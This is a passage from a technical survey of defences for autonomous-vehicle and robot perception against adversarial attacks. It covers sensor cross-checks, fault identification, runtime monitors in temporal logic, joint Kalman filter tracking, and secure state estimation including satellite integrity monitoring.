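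*AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier to detect tampering from successive images and from images taken by cameras with overlapping views, since tampering often makes images inconsistent over time, between cameras, or both. Comparing cameras should work best when the attacker alters only one camera's image. A misleading pattern painted on a real object appears in both views, so they still agree.

### One sensor against another

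Shen and colleagues, whose GPS attacks pushed a self-driving car's position estimate sideways, also proposed checking that estimate against lane markings. A camera measures the distance to the nearest lane line, and the check compares this with the distance implied by the estimated position and a map. During such an attack, the controller keeps the estimated position in the middle of the lane, so the real car drifts to one side. The measured distance to the line then shrinks while the estimated position stays centred. An alarm threshold well below 0.895 metres would leave time to react before the car left a local road. The check needs visible markings, and it cannot detect an error along the road because lane lines look the same further on.

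*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) proposes PoseGuard, a monitor for vehicles that share perception data. One vehicle could send false data that moves an object in another's view. PoseGuard first selects the objects that matter for safety, for example by moving each bounding box half a metre and testing whether this could change the driving decision. It then accepts a selected object if two vehicles' boxes for it overlap enough and their centres are close. Otherwise it compares the data that each vehicle's network extracted from the area around the object, and flags the object if the difference exceeds the 95th percentile of differences in clean cases.

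This threshold flags 5 per cent of the clean cases used to set it. Comparing only the area around one object makes the attack's signal three to nine times stronger than comparing the whole scene. Small manipulations still escape detection, but they also fail to move the object reliably, so the attacks the monitor misses are mostly those that have little effect.

### Which part is wrong

When two sensors disagree, the alarm does not show which one to distrust. Antonante, Carlone and colleagues study this problem with diagnostic graphs, which represent the parts of a perception system and the consistency tests between them. A set of faults is identifiable if no other permitted set of faults could have produced the same test results.

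Suppose that $n$ modules estimate the same quantity, and a test compares every pair. Two working modules always agree, and a working module always disagrees with a faulty one. Two faulty modules may agree or disagree. If at most $\kappa$ modules are faulty, the tests identify all of them exactly when

$$n \ge 2\kappa + 1$$

A working module then disagrees with at most $\kappa$ others, while a faulty one disagrees with at least $\kappa + 1$. With only $2\kappa$ modules, half could be faulty and agree among themselves, and the results would be the same if the other half were faulty instead.

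Two modules can therefore reveal a fault but not locate it, three can locate one fault, and locating two takes five. An attacker can violate the assumed limit $\kappa$. If one attack fools two of three cameras in the same way, the tests identify the third camera as faulty, although it is the only one working.

The monitor itself can also fail. In VOGUES, 8 per cent of false alarms came from mistakes by the detector or tracker, and the rest came from the pose estimator that checks them. For a similar reason, Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planning software rather than tell it to ignore the object.

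### The network's own signs of doubt

A monitor can also work without a second sensor if it examines the network itself. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for this. The correct answer is unknown during operation, so the monitor measures a substitute, such as the network's uncertainty or how much an input differs from the training data. It compares this value with an acceptable range and reports the result. Designers choose which inputs and intermediate results to monitor, test each monitor on artificially altered data, and keep logs to find later any failures the monitors missed.

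Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with NIC, a 2019 monitor designed for image classifiers. NIC records the activity in each layer of the network and in each pair of neighbouring layers, compresses these values, and scores how well they fit the patterns the classifier normally produces. It flags an image as adversarial if its pattern is unusual. Because NIC checks each frame separately, Man and colleagues flagged a sequence when enough of its frames, or enough consecutive frames, looked adversarial.

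PercepGuard did better in every comparison. NIC could not detect attacks that displayed an ordinary picture of a person on the back of a car, because such a picture causes no unusual activity. The comparison was not entirely fair to NIC, though, because the attacks targeted an object detector while NIC monitored a separate image classifier.

Low confidence is an unreliable sign of error. The attacks used against PercepGuard raise the detector's score for the wrong class above its scores for all others, and the researchers required a larger margin for the physical tests. A monitor that checks only for low confidence could miss these attacks entirely. Unfamiliar input is also an unreliable sign of error, since a network may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and a familiar one badly.

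Tests on blurred or noisy images show that a monitor responds to those changes, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who optimises inputs to defeat it. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that the reported accuracy of many attack detectors is disputed.

### Writing the checks in temporal logic

Engineers can state checks over time precisely in temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always during the last five steps" to ordinary "and" and "or". Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, use a form that refers only to the past. One of their rules concerns a lane change:

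$$\varphi = \Box_{[0,4]}\,p_f \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,4]}\,p_l \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,4]}\,p_r$$

The formula means that there has been enough space in front, on the left and on the right at the current step and each of the previous four. The box with the interval $[0,4]$ means "at all of these steps", and $\wedge$ means "and".

Each condition has a score that is positive when the condition holds and grows with the margin of safety. The score of the whole rule is the smallest of these 15 scores, so a single violation makes it negative. For "or" and "at some point", the monitor takes the largest score instead.

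The monitor has to estimate these scores from images. To allow for errors, Hoxha and colleagues measure how far the network overestimates the scores on separate calibration recordings, and choose a margin $q$ large enough to cover the overestimate in 90 per cent of them. The monitor certifies a situation as safe only if the estimated score minus $q$ is at least zero. Taking a minimum or maximum never produces an error larger than the largest error in its inputs, so the same calibration recordings work for many rules. An operator can change the rule without retraining the network.

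The rolling monitor estimates only the current scores and stores the earlier ones, while the semantic-basis monitor directly estimates summaries over whole time windows. On scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, the margin for the lane-change rule was 2.29 for the rolling monitor and 1.59 for the semantic-basis monitor. An estimated score of 2.0 exceeds only the second margin, so only the semantic-basis monitor would certify the situation.

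Under this rule, the semantic-basis monitor certified 77 per cent of time steps and the rolling monitor 68 per cent. Neither made a false certification, but none was possible because the rule held at every step in the test data. Another rule is more informative because it held in only 96 per cent of steps. The semantic-basis monitor wrongly certified 32 per cent of the other 4 per cent, which were unsafe. This is compatible with the 90 per cent guarantee, which covers a randomly chosen moment, because most moments are safe. A stricter version of the guarantee, covering whole recordings, removed the false certifications but reduced the share of certified steps from 85 to 52 per cent.

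Hoxha and colleagues did not test attacks. Their guarantee requires new recordings to resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker can deliberately violate this condition. The Waymo test also used simplified overhead images drawn from the recorded data, which are easier to interpret than camera footage. Hoxha and colleagues note that PerceMon, a 2021 tool for monitoring perception systems during operation, offers no statistical guarantee of this kind. But their own language has no expression for "every detected object", which a rule about labels or tracks in a busy street would need.

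### Implausible but real, plausible but false

Muller and colleagues report that when a driver starts to change lanes and then swerves back, PercepGuard can mistake this unusual but real movement for an attack. Their own monitor relies less on movement and more on appearance, which helps in this case. A stop sign on the back of a lorry would be harder for PercepGuard, since the label is correct but stop signs hardly ever move along the road.

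Muller and colleagues simulated false lane changes by shifting a tracked vehicle's box sideways, and PercepGuard detected none of these attacks. VOGUES detected them because the vehicle's wheels and bumpers had not moved with the box. But VOGUES cannot identify a realistic pedestrian projected onto a wall as fake, because the projection has a head and limbs like a real pedestrian.

A different threshold would not solve either problem. If a real swerve and a fabricated one produce the same sequence of boxes, every monitor that uses only the boxes gives both the same score and has to flag both or neither. Telling them apart requires a measurement that the attack did not change, such as a radar return from the car's true position.

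## Joint Kalman filters that track the target's neighbours

An attacker who hides one car usually leaves the cars around it visible. Joint Kalman filters use the detections of those cars to protect the target's track. Each nearby vehicle gets its own filter, so when the network stops detecting the target, the neighbour's detection already belongs to another track. Huang and colleagues proposed this design because the aerial tracker handled most false detections but not missed detections.

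### How the filters share out the detections

A primary track follows the target, and auxiliary tracks follow the vehicles near it. In each frame, the tracker goes through these steps:

1. Every filter predicts the position of its vehicle.
2. The tracker computes a likelihood for every pair of a detection and a track.
3. It sorts the pairs from the highest likelihood to the lowest and accepts them in that order. It skips a pair if the detection lies outside the track's gate, or if an earlier pair has already used the detection or the track.
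4. Each track that received a detection performs the usual correction. The others coast.
5. For each unused detection near the target, the tracker looks for an unused detection from the previous frame within a set distance. If it finds one, it starts an auxiliary track and takes the displacement between the two as the velocity. Otherwise it stores the detection for the next frame.
6. It deletes auxiliary tracks that are now far from the target.

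The likelihood measures how well a detection $z$ fits a track's prediction. For a position in an image it is

$$\mathcal{N}(z;\, H\hat{s}_k,\, S_k) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{|S_k|}}\; e^{-D_k^2/2}$$

where $D_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $|S_k|$ the determinant of the innovation covariance. The factor in front of the exponential makes a large difference after missed detections. Suppose the target's track has coasted for three frames, and a neighbour's detection lies 15 pixels from the target's prediction and 10 pixels from the neighbour's own. The Mahalanobis distances are 0.7 and 1.2, so a tracker that sorted by distance would give the detection to the target's track. The likelihood of that pair is only a quarter of the other's, because the target's prediction is spread over a much larger area. Sorting by likelihood therefore favours the track that is more certain of its position.

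Huang and colleagues let the designer choose the distances in steps 5 and 6, but the time needed to start a track sets a lower limit. A new neighbour has no track during the first two frames in which the network detects it, so the primary track can still use the neighbour's detections. An oncoming car at the same speed as the target gets 40 pixels closer each frame. The tracker therefore has to register the car at least 80 pixels away, or about 42 metres, for it to have a track by the time it passes.

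New tracks can also start with the wrong velocity. If two new cars drive one behind the other, 20 pixels apart, at 20 pixels per frame, the rear car is now where the front car was one frame earlier. Pairing those two detections gives a displacement of zero, so the tracker would start a track for a parked car.

### One hidden detection, with and without the neighbour's track

The two cars from the earlier example drive side by side, 15 pixels apart, and each has a settled track with an innovation variance of about 75. The attacker hides the target in frame 1 only.

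A single filter switches permanently to the neighbour. The joint filters give the following results when each visible car is exactly where its track predicts.

| Frame | Track | Detection | Distance (pixels) | Innovation variance | Likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neighbour's | Neighbour | 0 | 75 | 0.00213 | Accepted |
| 1 | Target's | Neighbour | 15 | 75 | 0.00047 | Detection already used |
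| 2 | Neighbour's | Neighbour | 0 | 75 | 0.00213 | Accepted |
| 2 | Target's | Target | 0 | 151 | 0.00105 | Accepted |
| 2 | Target's | Neighbour | 15 | 151 | 0.00050 | Both already used |
| 2 | Neighbour's | Target | 15 | 75 | 0.00047 | Both already used |

In frame 1, the target's track coasts. In frame 2, its gate is wider and still contains the neighbour, but the neighbour's detection is assigned to the neighbour's track, and the target's track picks up the target again. The target's track also recovers when a car is 30 pixels behind the target and the attack lasts three frames, a case in which a single filter fails.

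This protection can fail when the neighbour's detection falls outside the neighbour's own gate, which leaves it free to be assigned to the target. If the filter's model is exact and the two predictions are 15 pixels apart, the neighbour's detection falls inside the target's gate about 49 per cent of the time, but it falls inside the target's gate and outside the neighbour's only about 4 per cent of the time. For this geometry, joint filters therefore reduce the chance of a wrong assignment in a single attacked frame by a factor of about twelve.

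### Related methods that work differently

Vo, Mallick and colleagues, in *Multitarget Tracking*, list joint probabilistic data association, multiple-hypothesis tracking and random finite sets as the three most widely used approaches to following several targets. The third treats the number of targets as unknown too. The first two handle uncertainty about which detection belongs to which track, but neither simply accepts the best pairs in order.

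Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, introduced the single-target filter, which weights each measurement by the probability that it came from the target. Fortmann, Bar-Shalom and Scheffe (1983) extended it to several targets by computing their probabilities jointly. They applied it to passive sonar, where sensors often miss a target, and a simulation with two strongly interfering targets showed a large improvement.

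In frame 1 of the example, leaving aside false detections, this method gives an 82 per cent probability that the detection came from the neighbour and 18 per cent that it came from the target. The detection therefore gets a weight of 0.18 and moves the target's track 1.8 pixels sideways. The single filter would move it 10 pixels, and the joint filters of Huang and colleagues would not move it at all. If the attack continues, these small shifts add up. *Probabilistic Data Association Avoiding Track Coalescence* (Blom and Bloem, 2000) describes the method as very effective against clutter and missed detections but prone to merging neighbouring tracks.

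It also takes more computation. If tracks can go without a detection, two tracks and three detections allow 13 joint assignments, and ten tracks and ten detections allow about 235 million. Gates rule out most of these, but many can remain, and Baum, Willett and colleagues study ways to approximate the probabilities. Huang and colleagues' sorted list needs only 100 likelihoods for ten tracks and ten detections.

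Multiple-hypothesis tracking, which Donald Reid proposed in 1979, postpones the decision. As Brekke and Chitre (2018) describe it, Reid's tracker evaluates the probability of every feasible assignment, and later detections can change which history is most probable. In practice, the tracker has to discard unlikely hypotheses and merge similar ones to keep their number manageable.

How much the later detections help depends on the traffic. In the example, the correct history has a probability of 82 per cent after frame 1. After frame 2, when both cars are visible again, there is an 83 per cent probability that the target's track is on the target. Frame 2 adds almost nothing because the two cars move identically. If they had turned in different directions, it could have shown which history was correct.

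Joint filters also differ from redundant estimators, although both involve several filters. Each joint filter estimates the position of a different vehicle, so none provides a second estimate of the target's position. They all depend on the same network, so an attack that shifts every detection by the same amount would shift every track too.

### The combined test

Huang and colleagues show one attacked scene in which the single filter switched to the nearest vehicle when the target's detection disappeared. With joint filters, the primary track skipped the update, continued in a straight line and was back on the target after the attack.

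They then repeated the analysis of the 17-track scene, using both the joint filters and the monitor that raises an alarm when position uncertainty grows. Only the original track remained. The optimal values compare as follows.

| Measure | Single filter | Joint filters and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6.81 | Infinite |
| Representative value for robustness | 3.10 | Infinite |
| Resilience | 53.65 | 53.65 |
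| Representative value for resilience | 30.51 | 30.51 |

Robustness is infinite because the tree has no attacks left that exceed the tolerance. Huang and colleagues add that an attacker's effort is limited in practice anyway, since too much noise makes an image unrecognisable.

The infinite value is largely a result of how the analysis counts tracks that raise an alarm. When the attacker hides the target, the primary track either uses another detection or skips the update. The joint filters prevent the first outcome as long as each neighbour's detection goes to its own track. Skipping the update increases the uncertainty, so the monitor raises an alarm and the analysis removes the track from the tree. It does this even if the track coasts for one frame and then returns to its target, just as it does for a track that never returns.

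Removing a track after an alarm assumes that something stops the attack at that point, but Huang and colleagues do not specify a response. An operator could realistically ignore the alarm, given the monitor's probable false-alarm rate, and the filter would then keep coasting and might lose the car. The published values also cover only the two safeguards together. The robustness of the joint filters alone would be more useful to a designer who cannot stop the system at every alarm.

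The test again covers only one scene, and it does not include an attack that disrupts the neighbours' tracks as well as the target's. If a neighbour loses its own track, the primary track can again be matched to that neighbour, which is the weakness of the single filter. Such an attack would take more effort than hiding the target alone, so the tracker's robustness to it would be finite, but nobody has published a figure for it.

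The result supports the narrower claim that, in one scene, no attack that hid detections moved the track to another vehicle without an alarm. Such attacks had previously produced 16 false tracks in that scene, eight of them beyond the tolerance.

### Why resilience did not improve

The table repeats the single filter's resilience values, which looks odd next to the infinite robustness. If no attacked track remains, none has failed to recover, so by the same reasoning resilience should also be infinite.

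Huang and colleagues explain that they were considering the case where the track has already switched to a wrong vehicle and the filter has lost the history of the true target. A Kalman filter estimates the state of one object under fixed assumptions and cannot recover from such an extreme error. So the new design prevented the deviations of 53.65 and 30.51 in this scene, but it would be no better at recovering from them if they occurred.

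The published steps suggest that joint filters could even do worse than a single filter. Suppose the primary track has moved to a neighbour when the target becomes visible again. The target's detection is unused and close to the primary track, so after two frames the tracker starts an auxiliary track for it. From then on, the tracker assigns the target's detections to that track. A single filter might still return to the target if the target happened to come closest to its prediction, but the joint filters would keep the two identities swapped. Huang and colleagues do not discuss this case. A tracker could allow for it by recording where the primary track last skipped an update and treating new tracks that appear nearby as possible continuations of the target's track.

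### One-to-one matching in other trackers under attack

Most multi-object trackers already match each detection to at most one track. They commonly use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost, whereas Huang and colleagues accept the best pair first. Attacks on these trackers therefore provide broader evidence of how well one-to-one matching works as a defence.

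In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the Kalman filter and the Hungarian algorithm can reduce the harm from a fooled detector. They tested four trackers that use both (SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT) on seven maps of a driving simulator, altering 300 consecutive frames on each. The attack made the detector report large numbers of objects that were not there.

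The trackers' HOTA score, which combines the accuracy of detections with the consistency of identities, fell from 53–56 per cent to 15–17 per cent with YOLOv3, the older of the two detectors. The trackers did better with YOLOv4, but their score still fell to 25–27 per cent. Another measure starts at 100 per cent and subtracts all misses, false objects and identity switches as a percentage of the true objects. Its worst value was −773 per cent, or nearly nine errors for every true object.

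One-to-one matching offers little protection against invented objects, because it prevents two tracks from sharing a detection but does not check whether the detection is real. Huang and colleagues exclude invented detections from their threat model. In their design, an invented detection that persisted for two frames near the target would start an auxiliary track, which could then compete for the target's own detection.

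Wu and colleagues also tested applying one fixed alteration to every frame, which did less damage. Most of the false objects were birds with one detector and chairs with the other, which a tracker that follows only vehicles can discard. The study was done entirely in simulation and assumed an attacker who could alter the images digitally.

*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* describes an identity-transfer attack in which every detection is genuine. The attacker, a tracked neighbour, moves near the target in ways that depart from the tracker's linear prediction until the tracker matches detections to the wrong tracks. In simulation, the attack always succeeded against SORT when the attacker knew the algorithm, and it succeeded in up to 93 per cent of cases against five newer trackers that the attacker did not know. Simple manoeuvres by people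 in the real world succeeded in up to 45 per cent of cases.

This result matters most for joint filters, which rely on tracking a neighbour to avoid confusing it with the target. Here, the matching swaps the two objects even though both are visible and tracked. The covariance monitor would not help, because neither filter needs to skip an update.

Replacing the Kalman filters with a learned memory does not remove the problem. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacked trackers that use a neural network to carry each object's identity from frame to frame. In scenes with about 150 objects per frame, the attacks reduced the HOTA score of one tracker, MOTR, from 55 to 40 per cent. For another, Samba, a score for identity consistency fell from 72 to 23 per cent.

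### Why the joint filters do worse on curves

Huang and colleagues found the joint filters very effective when the target drove straight but less so when the attack began on a curve. They attribute the difference to the constant-velocity model, which always predicts a straight path. When the target turns, the prediction moves away from it, and a wrong assignment becomes more likely if there are many detections nearby.

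The table shows how quickly this happens for a car travelling at 50 km/h around a bend with a radius of 60 metres (about 110 pixels), assuming no measurement noise. It gives the calculated distance between the car and its predicted position in the frame where the car reappears.

| Frames hidden | Gate radius (pixels) | Error if the bend starts with the attack (pixels) | Error if the track is already in the bend (pixels) |
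|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 7 | 21 |
| 2 | 34 | 16 | 35 |
| 3 | 45 | 29 | 52 |

If the car enters the bend as the attack begins, it is still inside the gate after three hidden frames. If the car is already in the bend, the filter's estimate of its direction lags by about 15 degrees, and that error grows while the filter coasts. The car is at the edge of the gate after two hidden frames and outside it after three. The distance between the car and its predicted position then grows faster than the gate, so the track does not recover while the bend continues.

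With the joint filters, the primary track loses the car in this case because it coasts in the wrong direction, and it never uses a neighbour's detection. The car's unused detections then start an auxiliary track. The neighbours' tracks are also about 10 pixels off in the bend, so the neighbours' detections fall outside their own tracks' gates more often and become available to the primary track.

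### Filters with several motion models

An interacting multiple-model filter addresses the lag by running several motion models in parallel. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracks an unauthorised drone with six models: constant velocity, constant acceleration, and turns at 0.5 and 1.5 radians per second in each direction.

Each model $i$ has a probability $\mu_i$ of being the right one, and $p_{m|i}$ is the probability that the drone changes from model $i$ to model $m$ between steps. Yan and colleagues start from a 90 per cent chance that it stays with the same model. At each step, the filter first mixes the previous estimates, so that model $m$ starts from a weighted average with the weights

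$$\mu_{i|m} = \frac{p_{m|i}\,\mu_i}{\bar{c}_m}, \qquad \bar{c}_m = \sum_i p_{m|i}\,\mu_i$$

Every model then makes its own prediction and corrects it with the measurement in the usual way. The likelihood $\Lambda_m$ of the measurement under each model, which is the same Gaussian formula that the joint filters use, updates the probabilities:

$$\mu_m' = \frac{\Lambda_m\,\bar{c}_m}{\sum_n \Lambda_n\,\bar{c}_n}$$

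The final estimate $s$ and its covariance $P$ combine the models' estimates $s_m$ and covariances $P_m$:

$$s = \sum_m \mu_m'\,s_m, \qquad P = \sum_m \mu_m'\left(P_m + (s_m - s)(s_m - s)^{T}\right)$$

Suppose that in the bend the straight model and a turning model are equally probable, and that the turning model predicts the car's position exactly while the straight one is 10.5 pixels off. With an innovation variance of 75, a single detection raises the probability of the turning model from 50 to 68 per cent. After a few more detections the turning model has most of the probability, so when the attacker then hides the car, the filter keeps predicting positions along the curve.

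Yan and colleagues also adjust the probabilities of switching according to the estimated turn rate and the distance to no-fly zones. In 1,000 simulated runs, their filter had a lower median position error (0.026, presumably metres) than filters that each used only one of the six models. Its error was more than 5 per cent lower than each single-model filter's in at least three quarters of the runs. They did not compare it with a standard multiple-model filter, so it is unclear how much their own adjustments helped.

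They did not test an attack either, and missed detections limit what such a filter can do. The filter uses measurements to update the probabilities of its motion models, so if the attacker hides the car before it enters the bend, the filter has no evidence of a turn. If the correct turning model had a probability of 100 per cent before the car was hidden, three frames without a measurement would lower it to 73 per cent, given the switching probabilities that Yan and colleagues start from.

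The combined covariance also includes the disagreement between the models, so the gate widens when some predict a turn and others do not. The wider gate contains the true car more often but also admits more traffic. A multiple-model filter therefore works better alongside tracks for the neighbours than in place of them. Puranik and Tugnait's *Tracking of Multiple Maneuvering Targets Using Multiscan JPDA and IMM Filtering* combines such a filter with joint probabilistic data association over several frames for targets that manoeuvre in clutter, and illustrates the method in a simulation.

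### Appearance and road maps

Better motion models help a track stay on its target, but they do not return it to the target after it has switched to a neighbour. To recover the target, Huang and colleagues suggest using information the filter does not have, such as the vehicle's appearance or the road layout. They leave both to future work.

Appearance would help most with the swapped identities, because a tracker that stores the target's appearance could detect that it has switched to a different car. There is some evidence for this from other trackers. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks* describes an earlier attack that erased the true box and surrounded it with false ones, but did not work against advanced trackers with appearance models. However, the vehicles in the aerial images are so small that there is little to compare. An appearance model is also usually another neural network that an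 attacker can target. Wu and colleagues point out that OC-SORT, which has no such network, was about as accurate as Strong SORT, which has one, and they favour improving the filter and the matching instead.

A road map has the advantage that altering the camera image does not change it. A filter that coasts along the mapped road would follow the bend without needing any detections, which would remove the main cause of the loss on curves. At a junction it would have to follow each possible exit until the car reappears. The map could also rule out a switch to an oncoming car on the other carriageway. It could not separate two cars driving side by side in the same direction, because the target could plausibly be in either position.

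## Redundant estimates of the same position

Joint Kalman filters track more vehicles but still produce only one estimate of the target's position. An engineer needs a second estimate, from a different sensor or method, to check the first.

### Testing a disagreement

Two estimates of the same position never agree exactly, so a monitor needs to know how large a difference is normal. For estimates $s_a$ and $s_b$ with covariances $P_a$ and $P_b$, it can compute

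$$D^2 = (s_a - s_b)^{T}\left(P_a + P_b - P_{ab} - P_{ab}^{T}\right)^{-1}(s_a - s_b)$$

The matrix $P_{ab}$ describes how the errors of the two estimates vary together, and is zero if the errors are independent. If the errors are Gaussian and the matrices are correct, $D^2$ follows a chi-square distribution, like the normalised innovation squared.

Suppose a drone has two independent estimates of its horizontal position, each with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres along each axis. A test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent then raises an alarm when the estimates differ by more than 43 centimetres. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the estimates lie closer together without an attack, and the correct threshold is 30 centimetres. A designer who wrongly assumes independence would set the threshold at 43 centimetres and miss some attacks. Even with the correct threshold,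 the monitor would not detect an error common to both estimates, because the error cancels when the monitor subtracts one estimate from the other.

### How many corrupted sensors an estimator can correct

The rule from diagnostic graphs, that $2\kappa + 1$ modules can locate $\kappa$ faults, applies when every module estimates the same quantity. Robots usually combine sensors that measure different things, such as position and speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, derived a condition that covers such combinations. They consider a linear system without noise:

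$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + e_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $y_t$ contains the readings of $p$ sensors, and $e_t$ is what the attacker adds to them. The attacker controls at most $q$ sensors and can add any value to their readings. The set of attacked sensors is unknown to the estimator but stays the same over time.

An estimator can recover the state from $T$ measurements exactly when every non-zero vector $z$ satisfies

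$$\left|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\right| > 2q$$

where $\mathrm{supp}$ is the set of sensors with a non-zero entry. The vector $z$ stands for the difference between two possible states, so the condition requires any two states to produce different readings at more than $2q$ sensors. If they differed at only $2q$, an attacker could falsify half of those sensors. The data would then fit the first state with $q$ corrupted sensors and the second state with the other $q$, and no algorithm could tell which was true.

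*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expresses the condition in terms of observability. A system is observable if its measurements over time determine its state uniquely. The estimator can correct $q$ corrupted sensors exactly when the system stays observable after any $2q$ sensors are removed. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows that detecting the corruption only requires the system to stay observable after any $q$ sensors are removed.

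Suppose a robot is on a straight road, and its satellite receiver gives its position as 100 metres while its camera gives 103. The position is still observable if either source is removed, so the estimator can detect that one is corrupted. It cannot correct the error, because that would require the position to stay observable with both removed. If a third source also gives 100 and at most one source is corrupted, the position must be 100 metres. As with the modules, this fails if the attacker controls two of the three sources.

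An estimator can correct fewer corrupted sensors when the sensors measure different quantities. Suppose a robot has two position sensors and three speed sensors. Without the position sensors, it can work out how far it has moved but not where it started. Removing those two sensors therefore makes the system unobservable, so the estimator cannot correct even one corrupted position sensor, although the robot has five sensors.

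Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems can correct the maximum number of errors, which is the largest whole number below $p/2$, or two for five sensors. "Almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries. A speed sensor does not respond to position, so its row in $C$ contains an exact zero, and robots with such sensors can be among the exceptions.

An attack in this example would have to shift the position by a constant amount from the start to go undetected. If the robot knows its initial position, a sudden shift later would contradict the speed sensor readings. Fawzi and colleagues mention that prior knowledge of the state could help in this way, but leave it out of their analysis.

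Their ideal decoder looks for the state that would require the fewest corrupted sensors to explain the readings. This problem is NP-hard in general, so they also propose minimising the total size of the discrepancies. For position sources on the same scale, this gives the median at a single time step, so readings of 100, 100 and 103 give 100. Lee and colleagues keep the exact search but reduce the number of candidates. With ten sensors and up to two corrupted, their method tests 45 combinations, against about 1,000 for a search through every combination. A robot with five sensors has at most 32 combinations, so reducing the number tested matters little.

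The assumption of a fixed set of corrupted sensors is harder to justify for learned perception. Fawzi and colleagues argue that an attacker needs much longer to take over a sensor than the period over which the estimator works. But an adversarial pattern on a parked lorry could affect a robot's front camera and, a second later, its side camera, without taking over either. If the estimator uses both seconds of data, it has to treat two sensors as corrupted.

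Robots also move nonlinearly when they turn, and cameras measure positions through a nonlinear projection. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition of observability after sensor removal to nonlinear systems.

### What noise changes

Noise makes two position sources disagree even when neither is under attack, so a small attack can look like an ordinary error. Lee and colleagues show that such an attack can do only limited harm if the noise has a known maximum. Suppose each source has an error of at most 1 metre when it is not under attack. Under their general formula, an alarm is raised when either reading is more than 1.41 metres from the average, which means the readings differ by more than 2.83 metres. If there is no alarm and at most one source is corrupted, the average is at most 2.41 metres from the true position. Uncorrupted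 readings can differ by at most 2 metres, so in this simple case the alarm could be set to that difference, which would reduce the largest undetected error in the average to 2 metres.

Gaussian noise has no maximum, so the estimator has to collect evidence over time. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) runs a separate Kalman filter for every group of $p - k$ sensors, where $p$ is the total number of sensors and $k$ is the largest number the attacker can control. With three sensors, one of them attacker-controlled, this means three filters of two sensors each. For each sensor in a group, the method averages the squared difference between the reading and the group's prediction over a time window. It accepts the group if every average is close to the value expected without an attack.

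Suppose a position changes randomly by about 0.5 metres per step and each sensor has a standard deviation of 1 metre. A filter that combines two uncompromised sensors predicts the position with a variance of 0.5 square metres, so the squared difference between each measurement and the prediction should average 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 square metres. If an attacker adds 4 metres to one sensor's measurements, a filter that combines it with an uncompromised sensor settles 2 metres from the true position. The average for both sensors then rises to 5.5 square metres, and the test rejects the pair.

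An attack of 1 metre raises the average only to 1.75. With 100 measurements, the average has a standard error of 0.21, so the increase is hardly noticeable, but with 1,000 the standard error falls to 0.07 and the attack is clear. In the noiseless theory, by contrast, measurements beyond the number of state variables add nothing.

A group that passes the test may still contain a corrupted sensor. But as long as fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted, every group contains at least one uncorrupted sensor. The group's prediction must agree with that sensor on average, which limits the error. Mishra and colleagues prove that for long windows the average squared error is at most about that of the least accurate group of $p - k$ uncorrupted sensors. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker can make the corrupted sensors useless by replacing their readings with zeros.

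In the example, the guaranteed standard deviation is 0.71 metres, compared with 0.66 metres for a filter that uses all three sensors when there is no attack. Protection against one corrupted sensor therefore reduces accuracy only slightly. The drawback is delay, since a moving robot may have to act long before it has collected 1,000 measurements.

### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

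Satellite receivers have checked redundant measurements against each other for decades, using a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver measures its distance to several satellites and calculates four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so four satellites are enough for a position. With a fifth, it can detect one faulty signal, and with a sixth it can usually identify and exclude that signal. These numbers match the conditions for detecting and correcting one corrupted sensor, because the position must remain observable after the loss of any one satellite for detection and any two for correction.

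In the version based on residuals, the receiver finds the position that best fits all the measurements and checks how much disagreement is left. Let $z$ contain $n$ measurements with error covariance $\Sigma$, let $\hat{x}$ be the best-fitting values of the $m$ unknowns, and let $H$ describe how the measurements depend on them. For small errors,

$$r = z - H\hat{x}, \qquad r^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r \sim \chi^2_{\,n-m}$$

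With eight satellites there are 8 − 4 = 4 degrees of freedom, and the threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is 13.3. With four satellites, the fitted position matches the measurements exactly even if one measurement is wrong by a kilometre.

This test uses only measurements from the same moment, so unlike an innovation test, it does not depend on a prediction that earlier false measurements may have shifted. However, an attacker who imitates all the satellite signals can make them agree on a false position, which keeps the residuals small.

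### The same test for a landing aircraft

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapted this test to an aircraft that estimates its position from a camera image of the runway. A neural network finds the runway's four corners in the image. The corners' real coordinates are known, so the system can calculate the aircraft's pose (three position coordinates and three angles).

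For each corner, the network produces a map of how strongly each part of the image resembles that corner. A "soft argmax" turns the map into weights and takes the weighted average position, which can fall between pixels. On images from the LARD runway dataset, this gave an average error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. The same networks with a conventional output layer had errors of 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. The models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

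The network also predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. During training, it receives a penalty that has the following form for a single coordinate with error $e$ and predicted standard deviation $\sigma$:

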